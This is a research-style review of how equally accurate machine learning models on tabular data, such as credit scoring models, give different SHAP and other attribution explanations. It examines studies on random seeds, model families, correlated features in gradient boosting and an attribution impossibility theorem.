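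If an attribution is exact but partly reflects an accident of training, whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, distinguishes explaining how a model turns inputs into outputs from explaining how it captures real patterns in the world. Hancox-Li argues that people often want the second kind, and that they should then require explanations of equally accurate models to agree.

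Part of Hancox-Li's case comes from the philosophy of science. A result that several independent methods support is less likely to be an error, because all of the methods would have to be wrong. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. But models trained on the same table are not independent, because they share its shortcuts and often a learning algorithm. A hundred runs that all rely on collection calls are therefore little better as evidence than one. Hancox-Li leaves open how far equally accurate models count as independent. His argument is more convincing when such models disagree, since disagreement is a good reason not to read a real pattern into any one of them. *But Are You Sure?* similarly warns that explaining one of several near-optimal models may reveal little about the process behind the data.

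His other arguments concern the people a decision affects. Someone who is refused more credit will probably take the explanation as a justification, and will expect it to rest on something true about borrowers. Giving her one explanation without mentioning that a hundred others were equally good is, in his words, "a form of miseducation". He cites an analysis of data on reoffending in which equally accurate models that relied less on criminal history relied more on race, so a single model that relies little on race doesn't show that race is unimportant in the data.

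The freedom to choose among such models also creates a moral hazard. If $b$ in the two-feature example were a proxy for ethnicity, a lender could pick the model with weights 1.1 and −0.1 over its mirror image without losing accuracy. It could then truthfully tell refused applicants that $b$ had counted slightly in their favour. Other researchers see the choice as an advantage because it lets experts pick a model that makes sense. Hancox-Li replies that expert knowledge will rarely narrow the options to one, and that the organisation will have an incentive to choose the best-looking explanation from those that remain.

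The obvious reply is that an explanation need only describe the deployed model, because that model made the decision, not the others that the lender could have trained. The US rules on refusals also require the lender to give the factors that it actually considered. Telling the applicant that $a$ and $b$ contributed 0.5 each would be closer to the truth about borrowers but false about the decision. Hancox-Li agrees that describing only the deployed model can be appropriate, for instance when the readers are experienced data scientists who know that other models were possible. He objects to giving such an explanation without context to people with no technical background.

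The reply is right about what a refusal notice should contain, but it doesn't settle whether the lender was justified in using that model, which matters more to some applicants than the wording of the notice. Mukundan and colleagues propose that when the evidence leaves a range of possibilities open, an institution should ask whether its action is justified across the whole range. Refusing the applicant with $a = b = 1$ may well be justified, since both models give her a score of 1 and differ only in the reasons. An applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 1.05 with one model and 0.45 with the other. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.8, whether he gets the loan depends on the training run. He would score 0.75 with the true weights and be approved, but a notice that accurately described the model that refused him would not reveal this.

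## How far equally accurate models differ in their explanations

The two-feature example shows that equally accurate models can have different explanations for the same applicant. Researchers have studied how often this happens by training many models on the same table and comparing their explanations. When only the random seed changes, the features with the largest attributions often differ, but their attributions seldom change sign. Explanations usually differ more between model families, by an amount that depends on the explainer and the measure of agreement.

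### Retraining with a new seed

In 2022, Brunet and colleagues tested this on three public tables of credit card defaults, serious late payments and car insurance claims. For each table, they tried 408 configurations of logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons and a tabular ResNet, a deeper neural network. They then trained the best configuration 100 times on the same rows, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the training batches.

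They also formed a mixed set from the 36 best of the 1,224 models they had trained during the search. These models could differ in family and settings, and they differed in their training rows because each run's seed determined the data split.

Brunet and colleagues computed Shapley values for 1,000 people with every model, using the same background rows and sampled feature subsets for each, so explainer noise can't account for the differences. Two explanations of the same person disagreed if their three largest contributions, in any order, came from different features or had different signs. Two explanations contradicted each other if any feature in either one's top three had opposite signs in the two. The table shows how often each outcome occurred between pairs of models, averaged over the 1,000 people. Each range covers two backgrounds, the average applicant and a sample of 100 training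 rows.

| Table | Disagreement, new seeds only | Disagreement, mixed set | Contradiction, new seeds only | Contradiction, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | 51.1–72.1% | 79.4–83.5% | 2.3–7.9% | 36.5–46.6% |
| Late payments | 35.6–54.1% | 59.9–66.9% | 2.4–3.4% | 6.6–11.1% |
| Insurance claims | 43.4–48.1% | 76.6–78.4% | 0.2–0.8% | 13.0–19.2% |

Retraining with a new seed could easily change the list of reasons a refused applicant receives, but it would seldom make a feature that had counted against her count in her favour. Such reversals were far more common in the mixed set, but that set combines several causes, so the increase isn't due to the choice of model family or settings alone.

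The measure of disagreement is strict because a change in one of the three features is enough for two lists to count as different. If each feature had an independent 80% chance of keeping its place and sign, the lists would differ 49% of the time. The models' decisions differed less often than their explanations. With thresholds that accepted half of all applicants, two models made different decisions for 4.35% to 12.7% of applicants, depending on the table and the set of models.

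When only the seed varied, explanations that compared people with the average applicant were less stable on all three tables than those that used 100 real rows. One possible reason is that the average applicant is unlike any real one. When each category has its own yes-or-no column, the average can be 0.4 in the column for graduates, and training does little to constrain a network's output for such a row. Averaging over 100 rows also smooths out some of the differences between models.

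### Why confident predictions can have unstable reasons

A lender might hope that uncertain predictions would show which explanations to distrust. Brunet and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed about a person's risk. For $n$ models with predicted probabilities $f_1(x),\dots,f_n(x)$, their measure is

$$H\Bigl[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i(x)\Bigr]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H[f_i(x)],$$

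where $H$ is entropy, which is highest for a probability of 0.5 and zero for 0 or 1. If every model predicts 0.5, the measure is 0, because the models agree that the case is a toss-up. If half of them predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, it is 0.37.

On the credit card and insurance tables, this uncertainty was almost unrelated to how well the models' top five features agreed, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On the late-payment table, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so more uncertain predictions tended to have less stable explanations.

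The measure depends only on the models' outputs for the applicant's own row, whereas a Shapley value also depends on their outputs when some of her features are replaced. When $a = b = 1$, the linear models with weights 1.1 and −0.1 and with weights −0.1 and 1.1 both give a score of 1. The measured uncertainty is therefore zero, but the two features' attributions are swapped between the models. Conversely, two models that differ only by a constant give every applicant different scores but identical Shapley values, because Shapley values are computed from differences between a model's outputs, in which the constant cancels.

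For ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, Brunet and colleagues worked out when a contribution can change sign. If the features are centred at zero, the Shapley value of feature $k$ is its weight $\theta_k$ times its value $x_k$, so it changes sign exactly when the weight does. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of the features' variances and covariances, $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty and $\theta^*$ the best weights. The models whose penalised loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum then form an ellipsoid around $\theta^*$, and each weight can move by at most

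$$|\theta_k-\theta_k^*|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\bigl[(\Sigma+\alpha I)^{-1}\bigr]_{kk}}.$$

With two features of variance 1, no penalty and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each weight can move by 0.1 if the features are uncorrelated, so a best weight of 0.2 can't change sign. If their correlation is 0.95, the weight can move by 0.32, so it could change sign. A penalty of 0.2 cuts that movement to 0.15, though it also pulls the two best weights towards each other, as in the earlier example. The formula gives the range that near-equal loss permits, but not how often training would reach the ends of it.

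### Random choices and tuning choices

Brunet and colleagues changed the starting weights and the batch order together. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, published in September 2026, separates them and adds a third source of randomness, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step. The researchers trained perceptrons with two hidden layers on three tables of 5,000 to 7,797 rows and 21 to 617 features. In each group of 100 networks, they either varied one source and fixed the other two or varied all three. They used four batch sizes and trained 4,800 networks in total.

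They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, of the best in their group. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for a row, they measured top-k agreement between the two explanations, using four attribution methods that included plain gradients and integrated gradients. Changing the starting weights generally produced the lowest agreement. Changing the batch order or the dropout pattern affected the explanations less, and changing everything at once had about the same effect as changing the starting weights alone.

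Varying the starting weights also made accuracy less consistent, with a standard deviation on the widest table of 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for the other two sources. Fewer networks therefore came close to the best one, but their explanations differed more. So a developer can't infer how much explanations differ from the number of near-optimal networks, or the reverse.

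Two features of the design may exaggerate the role of the starting weights. All the networks with fixed starting weights began from the same draw, and other draws might have been more sensitive to batch order or dropout. Training also used a small step size of 0.001, which may have kept the networks close to where they began. A lender could make its explanations more repeatable by always using the same starting weights, but the explanations would still depend on one arbitrary draw, and the data wouldn't support the model's responses any better.

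Logistic regression has almost no randomness of this kind, but its explanations can still depend on how the developer tunes it. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained 1,000 models on each of ten random splits of a breast cancer table with 569 rows and 30 features, and did the same with the COMPAS data on reoffending. The models' penalty on large weights varied over a ten-thousand-fold range. Bensmail computed a global attribution for each model from SHAP values and clustered the attributions. On both tables, every split produced two groups with nearly equal accuracy, about 96% to 98% for breast cancer and 68% to 70% for COMPAS. With the penalty fixed, all 1,000 attributions fell into one group.

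The result for the fixed penalty was certain in advance, because the fitting procedure is deterministic and the training rows were the same. The evidence for two groups is less convincing, because the method subtracts the average attribution from each one and scales the remainder to length 1 before clustering. If the attributions lay evenly along a straight line, this step would move each of them to one of two opposite points, and a smooth drift would look like two separate kinds of explanation. Bensmail objects that the penalty can't be what separates the groups, since both contain penalties from nearly the whole range. But this overlap is hard to explain unless something else varied between runs, because a deterministic procedure fitted to the same rows must give nearly equal models for nearly equal penalties.

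The experiment shows that tuning can change a model's explanations and predictions while accuracy stays about the same. In one split of the breast cancer data, a representative model from one group gave a malignant tumour a 72% chance of being malignant, while the other group's representative gave it 4%. The two models' predictions differed by more than 30 percentage points for 15 of about 171 test cases.

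Bensmail also found two partly overlapping groups among random forests trained on the breast cancer data. The runs varied the seed, the number and depth of the trees, and the number of features available at each split, so they don't show the effect of the seed alone. A forest that can choose among only a few features at each split will probably spread its reliance over more features than one that can choose among all of them.

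### Comparing trees, linear models and neural networks

In the largest comparison between model families, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of 24 tables, with default settings and three seeds. The study compared the SHAP values of every pair of models on the test rows where all five predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. It measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two explanations put the features in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

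Thackshanaramana counts a correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement, and 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons fell below that level. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons, though only 8.0% had no top-three feature in common. The correlation averaged 0.71 to 0.73 among the three boosting packages, 0.59 to 0.61 between those packages and the random forest, and only 0.40 to 0.43 between the logistic regression and the tree ensembles.

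A smaller experiment added multilayer perceptrons:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree ensembles | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree ensemble | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree ensemble | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

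The explanations of two neural networks disagreed nearly as often as those of a linear model and a tree ensemble. Thackshanaramana concludes that the model family determines the explanation, but concedes that this result doesn't fit that conclusion neatly. For a lender that uses neural networks, retraining may change the reasons given for a decision almost as much as switching to another model family would.

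In the Adult income dataset, the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases for 200 people who received the same prediction from XGBoost and logistic regression. The main factors were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. Thackshanaramana points out that an auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign in the logistic regression explanation but not in the XGBoost one. However, the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost may also rely on sex even when sex is not among its top features.

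Predicting the same class is a weak form of agreement, since one model may give that class a probability of 51% and another 99%. The models also differed in accuracy, with logistic regression averaging 79.2% across the tables and the tree ensembles 81.8% to 82.7%. Some of the disagreement between their explanations therefore reflects real differences in their predictions and accuracy.

Thackshanaramana also used different explainers for the two model families, TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP, with 1,000 samples, for logistic regression. Repeated KernelSHAP runs varied little compared with the differences between models, so random noise is an unlikely cause. But repeating the runs can't detect a systematic difference in how the two explainers fill in absent features. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to every model on five of the tables, average agreement was 0.658 between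 two tree ensembles and 0.580 between a tree ensemble and a linear model. This gap of 0.078 is less than a third of the 0.261 found with SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, which makes all models look more alike. Using a single explainer and fewer tables could also have reduced the gap.

Thackshanaramana regards a control experiment on 20 tables as the central result. With identical training rows, the explanations of XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while those of XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana infers that retraining explains none of the disagreement. But XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns by default, so changing the seed changes nothing, and the experiment compared each model with a copy of itself. The experiment does rule out different training rows as the reason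 XGBoost and logistic regression disagree, but it does not measure how much explanations vary when training is actually random.

Thackshanaramana also offers a way to identify applicants whose explanations are unstable, which prediction uncertainty mostly fails to do. The lender trains several models, keeps those that predict the same class for the applicant, and averages the rank correlations between their explanations. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of the first four 89.2% of the time when their average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same tables as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

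### Whether more data would bring explanations together

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem that if the true relationship contains an interaction between features, two tree models' explanations will agree better than those of a tree model and a linear model by some fixed amount, however much data there is. In the proof, Thackshanaramana argues that two tree models approach the same function as their training data grows, so their explanations must become the same, and that a linear model can't reproduce the effect of the interaction.

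Whether similar functions must have similar explanations depends on how the explainer fills in absent features. For conditional Shapley values, the argument works. If $f$ and $g$ are two models and $X$ is a random row of real data, then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\phi_i^{f}(X)-\phi_i^{g}(X))^2\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr].$$

*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) proves that the mean squared difference between two models' conditional attributions for a feature can't exceed the mean squared difference between their predictions. Learning the value of one more feature changes the expected difference between the predictions by an amount whose mean square is within this bound, and averaging these changes over the orders of the features keeps it within the bound.

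Marginal Shapley values have no such guarantee, because they also depend on the models' outputs for artificial rows. The earlier model that adds 10 when $b$ is far below $a$ has a mean squared difference from $f = a$ of about 0.0001, yet at $a = b = 1$ its marginal value for $b$ is −1.51 instead of 0. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) notes that when features are dependent and the distance between models is measured over the data distribution, marginal explanations generally don't change continuously with the model. Marginal values do have a guarantee if the features are independent, or if the ratio of a combination's frequency among the artificial rows to its frequency among the real rows never exceeds some fixed number. Correlated normally distributed features never meet the second condition.

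The theorem's proof mixes the two definitions. It starts from conditional expectations, but for linear models it replaces each absent feature with its overall average, which is the marginal calculation. The two can give very different values when features are correlated, as the example of $f = a$ showed.

Even if the Shapley values did converge, their ranks might not. Suppose a prediction depends on three of ten features, and the other seven have tiny contributions that vary at random between models. The order of those seven stays random however small their contributions become. If the three important features always rank first, second and third, the expected rank correlation between two models is only 0.66.

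The gap between linear models and tree ensembles can remain even if the true relationship has no interactions, contrary to another part of the theorem. For example, if the outcome is $a^2 + b$, with $a$ spread symmetrically around zero and independent of $b$, the best linear model gives $a$ a weight of zero, because its positive and negative values have the same effect. A good tree ensemble will learn the curve and often rank $a$ first.

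The measured gap between trees and linear models doesn't depend on the theorem, but these examples affect how to interpret it. When a linear model misses a real curve or interaction, its explanation differs from a tree ensemble's because it has learned less from the data. The two models are then not equally well supported, and a large enough test set can often show which one fits better. Within a model family, marginal explanations may not converge with more data if the features are strongly dependent.

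### How the choice of measure can reverse the order of families

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (November 2026) compared model families using one explainer, KernelSHAP. Their models predicted whether shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea, using 5,964 records and 47 features, 43 of which were yes-or-no columns for countries and product groups. They trained a logistic regression, three perceptrons, a random forest and a boosted ensemble with 100 seeds each. Each seed also selected new training and test rows. For the first 20 seeds, they computed global attributions from 100 test shipments per model.

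Over the full ranking of 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.917 between seeds, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. For the five most important features, the tree ensembles were more stable than logistic regression. Balfaqih and Arief measured this top-five agreement by the Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. It was 0.80 for the boosted ensemble, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.38 for the baseline perceptron. Two lists score 0.67 if they share four of their five features and 0.43 if they share three. The boosted ensemble therefore usually kept at least four of its top five features, while the perceptron typically kept only two or three.

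The two measures can conflict because most of the 47 features are columns for countries with few shipments. Trees barely use these columns, so their order in the full ranking is mostly noise. The table shows how far apart the measures can be for two rankings of 47 features.

| Change between the two rankings | Rank correlation | Top-five Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The top five stay the same and the other 42 are in random order | 0.29 on average | 1 |
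| The top five swap places with the next five and nothing else changes | 0.986 | 0 |

Top-k agreement is more relevant to a refused applicant, because she will see only a few reasons, though near-ties can make it drop sharply. Other measures depend on differences that no applicant would notice. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed) reported a consistency of about 33% for neural networks and 94% for kernel methods on images. It measured consistency by how easily a classifier could tell two models' explanations apart, and even a tiny constant shift can make them distinguishable.

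The same conflict appears between model families in the freight study. The full rankings of different models, averaged over seeds, correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, but the average Jaccard similarity of their top five features was only 0.44. Logistic regression and the two smaller perceptrons relied heavily on destinations and product groups, while the tree ensembles and the largest perceptron relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. Balfaqih and Arief checked that the models used the features that SHAP ranked highest. Replacing the top five features with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features.

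The tree ensembles were also the most accurate, at about 87%, compared with 83% to 85% for the others, so some of the disagreement is between more and less accurate models, as in the 24-table study. These global attributions average absolute values, so they can't show whether a feature's contribution to the prediction for an individual shipment changed or reversed sign. For example, a feature could stay in the top five in every run but count towards air transport for a given shipment in one run and against it in the next.

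Using a different measure for each model family can also make one family look better. For the Bank of England working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (2023), Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues trained neural networks with various seeds and settings on the credit card data that Brunet and colleagues had used. The most recent repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of the networks and the least important in another 34%, while the customer's sex was the most important in 9%. Logistic regression gave almost the same explanation every time.

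The contrast between the networks and the logistic regressions is less informative than it looks. The researchers judged the networks by approximate SHAP values and the logistic regressions by their coefficients. They varied the logistic regressions mainly by changing the solver, but all solvers search for the same best solution. The networks' similar accuracy is also weak evidence that they were equally good. They scored about 78% to 80%, but 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a model that never predicted default would have scored almost as well. Some of the networks may have learned very little, in which case their feature rankings would mean little.

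Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues also report that the networks' predictions were more alike than their explanations, with average similarities of 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations. But each scale runs from 0 for the least similar pair of networks to 100 for the most similar pair, so the two averages have different units. Changing the seed lowered similarity by 8.3 points for predictions and 3.9 for explanations. These figures don't support a simple claim that seeds change explanations but not predictions.

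Choosing among accurate models also means choosing among their explanations. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that automated search can find an accurate model whose SHAP values support a conclusion chosen in advance.

None of these comparisons included a pretrained tabular model such as TabPFN. A lender doesn't train such a model, so new starting weights can't change its explanations. The explanations could still change when the lender adds or replaces labelled rows, or when the developer releases a new version. Stability between two uses of the same version would be weak evidence that the data support the model's responses, because both uses share any chance effects of pretraining.

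## Correlated features in gradient-boosted trees

In the comparisons so far, the most important features were more consistent for boosted trees than for neural networks. Collinear features can be an exception. When two columns carry nearly the same information, a tiny difference in the sampled rows can decide which one a tree splits on. Two related papers from 2026 argue that boosting amplifies the effect of this chance choice, and that no ranking of collinear features can meet three reasonable-looking requirements at once. The amplification is much weaker than their formula predicts, and the impossibility theorem is correct but applies narrowly.

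### What an early split leaves for the next tree

In gradient boosting, each new tree fits the residuals, which are the errors left by the earlier trees. The model adds only a fraction of the new tree's output, set by a learning rate such as 0.1. At that rate, a single tree removes a tenth of the error it could explain, and later trees fit the rest.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose that gradient boosting favours whichever collinear feature it uses first. An early split on $A$ also removes signal that $B$ shares, so $B$ becomes less useful to later trees. They argue that $A$ keeps a slight advantage in the residuals, which builds up over hundreds of rounds until $A$ has most of the importance.

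To illustrate this, they replace each tree with a regression on one feature. A feature's gain is its squared covariance with the residual, and each round uses the feature with the larger gain. The table shows four rounds with a correlation of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. In their example, the outcome is $A$ plus noise. The last two columns show the results when the outcome is $0.5A + 0.5B$ plus noise and the first round uses $A$ to break a tie.

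| Round | Gains of $A$ and $B$, only $A$ matters | Feature used | Gains of $A$ and $B$, both matter equally | Feature used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.810 | $A$ | 0.903, 0.903 | $A$ |
| 2 | 0.810, 0.656 | $A$ | 0.731, 0.747 | $B$ |
| 3 | 0.656, 0.531 | $A$ | 0.604, 0.605 | $B$ |
| 4 | 0.531, 0.430 | $A$ | 0.500, 0.490 | $A$ |

When only $A$ affects the outcome, boosting chooses it every time. The gain of $A$ is 1.23 times that of $B$ before the first round, and this ratio never changes. If the first round had used $B$ instead, the ratio would have risen to 1.29. Boosting therefore keeps choosing $A$ because $A$ affects the outcome, not because it used $A$ first.

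When both features matter equally, using $A$ makes $B$ the better choice in the next round. Each round uses the feature with the smaller accumulated weight, so the two weights stay close together. Caraker and colleagues concede that no concentration arises here. They suggest that real trees upset this balance because these trees split at thresholds, have several levels and often use only some of the columns. They do not derive the concentration from these differences, so their evidence for first-mover bias is experimental.

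### Why a very large model was the least reproducible

They simulated tables with 5,000 rows and 50 features, divided into ten groups of five correlated features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. They repeated each experiment 50 times with new data and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the global attributions from different repetitions.

In one test, researchers examined a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the largest share of the group's importance assigned to any one feature grew steadily. That share stayed flat when they averaged attributions over independently trained models with the same total number of trees. They conclude that importance becomes concentrated because each tree depends on the previous ones.

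Another possible cause is that longer boosting fits the training data more closely, including chance differences between collinear features. In this test the true weights are 0.2, and least-squares estimates from the 2,800 training rows would vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.027. A longer run could pick up more of this variation even if the first split had no special influence. Averaging over models doesn't separate the two causes, because it also evens out imbalances unrelated to the first split.

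The most striking result comes from a single model with about 15,000 trees. The table compares it with the ordinary practice of training 30 XGBoost models with different settings and keeping the best. Prediction error is the root-mean-square error, which cannot fall below about 0.5 because of the noise.

| Correlation within groups | Stability, best of 30 | Stability, 15,000 trees | Error, best of 30 | Error, 15,000 trees |
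|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.611 | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.620 | 0.768 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.610 | 0.728 |

The very large model had the least reproducible attributions at every correlation, including zero, where no collinear features compete. The gap in stability was 0.017 at zero, 0.007 at 0.5 and 0.020 at 0.9, so collinearity explains only part of it. The large model also predicted considerably worse, which suggests that it had fitted noise. The experiment shows that adding trees to one boosted model does not make its explanations more reproducible, but it gives only weak support for first-mover bias as the reason.

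In a separate experiment to measure how much the choice of model matters, Caraker and colleagues crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds at a correlation of 0.9. For the best-of-30 procedure, the model seed accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the dataset for 38%. A lender that retrained on the same rows with a new seed would see about as much change in importance as one that collected a new sample of the same size.

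### Column sampling

If column sampling gives each tree a random 10 of 50 columns, about 90% of the trees that receive at least one of two collinear features receive only one. The two features are therefore rarely candidates for the same split, and the model has to use both. If each tree receives 40 of the 50 columns, the figure is only about a third.

Low column sampling should therefore spread importance more evenly, and Caraker and colleagues say that it weakens first-mover bias without removing it. They also list it among the reasons one feature can gain an advantage by chance. Their results don't show which effect is larger. At a correlation of 0.9, the 15,000-tree model, which used low column sampling, had a stability of 0.938, compared with 0.956 for a 2,000-tree model that sampled 80% of the columns. Because the number of trees also differed, the comparison is weak evidence about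 the effect of column sampling.

### Real tables

On real data, the researchers kept the rows fixed and retrained the models with new seeds. The best-of-30 procedure had a stability of 0.969 on California house prices (8 features) and 0.840 on superconductor properties (81 features), where the very large model had a stability of 0.721. On the breast cancer table, in which 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, the best-of-30 procedure had a stability of 0.376. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 lowered this to 0.339.

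These figures include the effects of both the seed and the model settings, because each search could select a different depth, learning rate or column sampling. They are a fair measure of what happens when a data scientist repeats the whole search. Averaging attributions over independently trained models made them much more reproducible on the breast cancer table.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn from how boosting treats collinear features to what any ranking of them can achieve. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the global attribution of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its mean absolute SHAP value. They define three properties of a ranking:

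- It is *faithful* to a model $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

This meaning of "complete" differs from the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, where it means that the contributions add up to a prediction difference.

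The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model $f$ gives $j$ the larger attribution and some other model $f'$ gives it to $k$. Suppose a ranking were faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it ranks one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it also ranks $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k$ to rank above $j$, a contradiction. If the ranking instead puts $k$ above $j$, the same argument works with $f$ in place of $f'$. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

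The proof does not depend on correlation, boosting, Shapley values, or $f$ and $f'$ being equally accurate. These matter only for whether suitable models exist. Such models do exist if swapping the two features' columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and training treats all columns alike. Ignoring ties, each order of the two features then has probability one half across training runs on fresh data, so any fixed order conflicts with half of the models.

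Caraker and colleagues state that zero correlation avoids the problem, but this symmetry argument applies to uncorrelated features too. Two independent features with equal effects will also change places between runs. Collinearity matters because it makes individual attributions noisier, so that features with unequal effects can change places as well. Suppose the average attributions of two features differ by $\Delta$, and this difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the variation is normal, the share of runs with the less common order is

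$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 31% if the gap is half the standard deviation and 2.3% if it is twice as large.

Strongly correlated features can still have a stable ranking. In a table of 32,581 LendingClub loans, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

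### How much credit the first feature receives

Caraker and colleagues also derive how much more importance the first-chosen feature should receive than another in its group. Once a model knows $A$, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $B$ is new information. They assume that the number of splits on $B$ shrinks in the same proportion, and that attributions are proportional to the number of splits. The ratio between the two attributions is then

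$$\frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_B}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

For 100 splits and a correlation of 0.9, this ratio gives about 84 splits on $A$ and 16 on $B$. Lean verified that the ratio follows from the assumptions, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. The regression example above casts doubt on the assumptions, since boosting kept two equally useful features nearly in balance.

The researchers tested the formula by counting splits in XGBoost models with 100 trees, trained on 2,000 simulated rows with two groups of five features. Based on the results, they corrected the formula to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$. A single split turns a continuous feature into two levels and captures $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normal variable, so $\alpha$ should be about 0.64 for trees with one split. The table uses the best-fitting value, 0.60.

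| | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Corrected formula | 1.18 | 1.95 | 2.18 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the original formula gives a ratio four to eight times the measured one. Its ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, while the corrected formula's ratio never exceeds 2.5. For trees of depth 3, the ratio barely depends on the correlation. For trees of depth 10, it is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance comes from something other than the correlation.

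These are ratios of split counts, and the SHAP value per split varies widely. Its standard deviation across models was about 35% of its mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues call their quantitative results order-of-magnitude predictions, but the original formula is too inaccurate even for that when features are strongly correlated.

### Random forests and Lasso

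A random forest trains its trees independently, so the splits in one tree don't affect those in another. If each split is a coin toss between two equally useful features, 400 splits will typically divide into about 210 and 190, a ratio of 1.1. With 10,000 splits, the ratio falls to about 1.02. Adding trees therefore makes the two features' importances more equal, but it doesn't make their ranking more stable, because either feature is still equally likely to rank first.

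A forest divides importance evenly among correlated features only if chance decides which one each split uses. When it considers every feature at every split, it can repeatedly choose the one with a slight advantage. *Understanding the regulation of star formation within TNG100 galaxies on kpc-scales* (2026) used such forests on simulated galaxies, whose properties are highly correlated. The forests gave the dominant feature more importance than XGBoost did, the reverse of the predicted contrast.

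Dividing importance equally can also mislead. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), theory suggests that fully redundant features share their group's importance equally, so each feature in a large group receives little. If six copies of a debt column share an importance of 0.6, each gets 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated column with 0.2. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) attributes a similar bias to correlated features competing for splits. The problem extends to permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after one column is shuffled. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) proves that, in a simplified setting, each feature's permutation importance shrinks faster as the number of correlated features grows.

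For Lasso, a linear model that tends to drop redundant features, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation because they assume that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each group. Lasso often does this when correlations are strong and the penalty is heavy, but not always. If two features have equal effects and a correlation of 0.5, Lasso gives them equal weights with unlimited data, because the best solution is unique and swapping the columns leaves the problem unchanged. Caraker and colleagues did not test their predictions for Lasso or random forests experimentally.

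### How often rankings change

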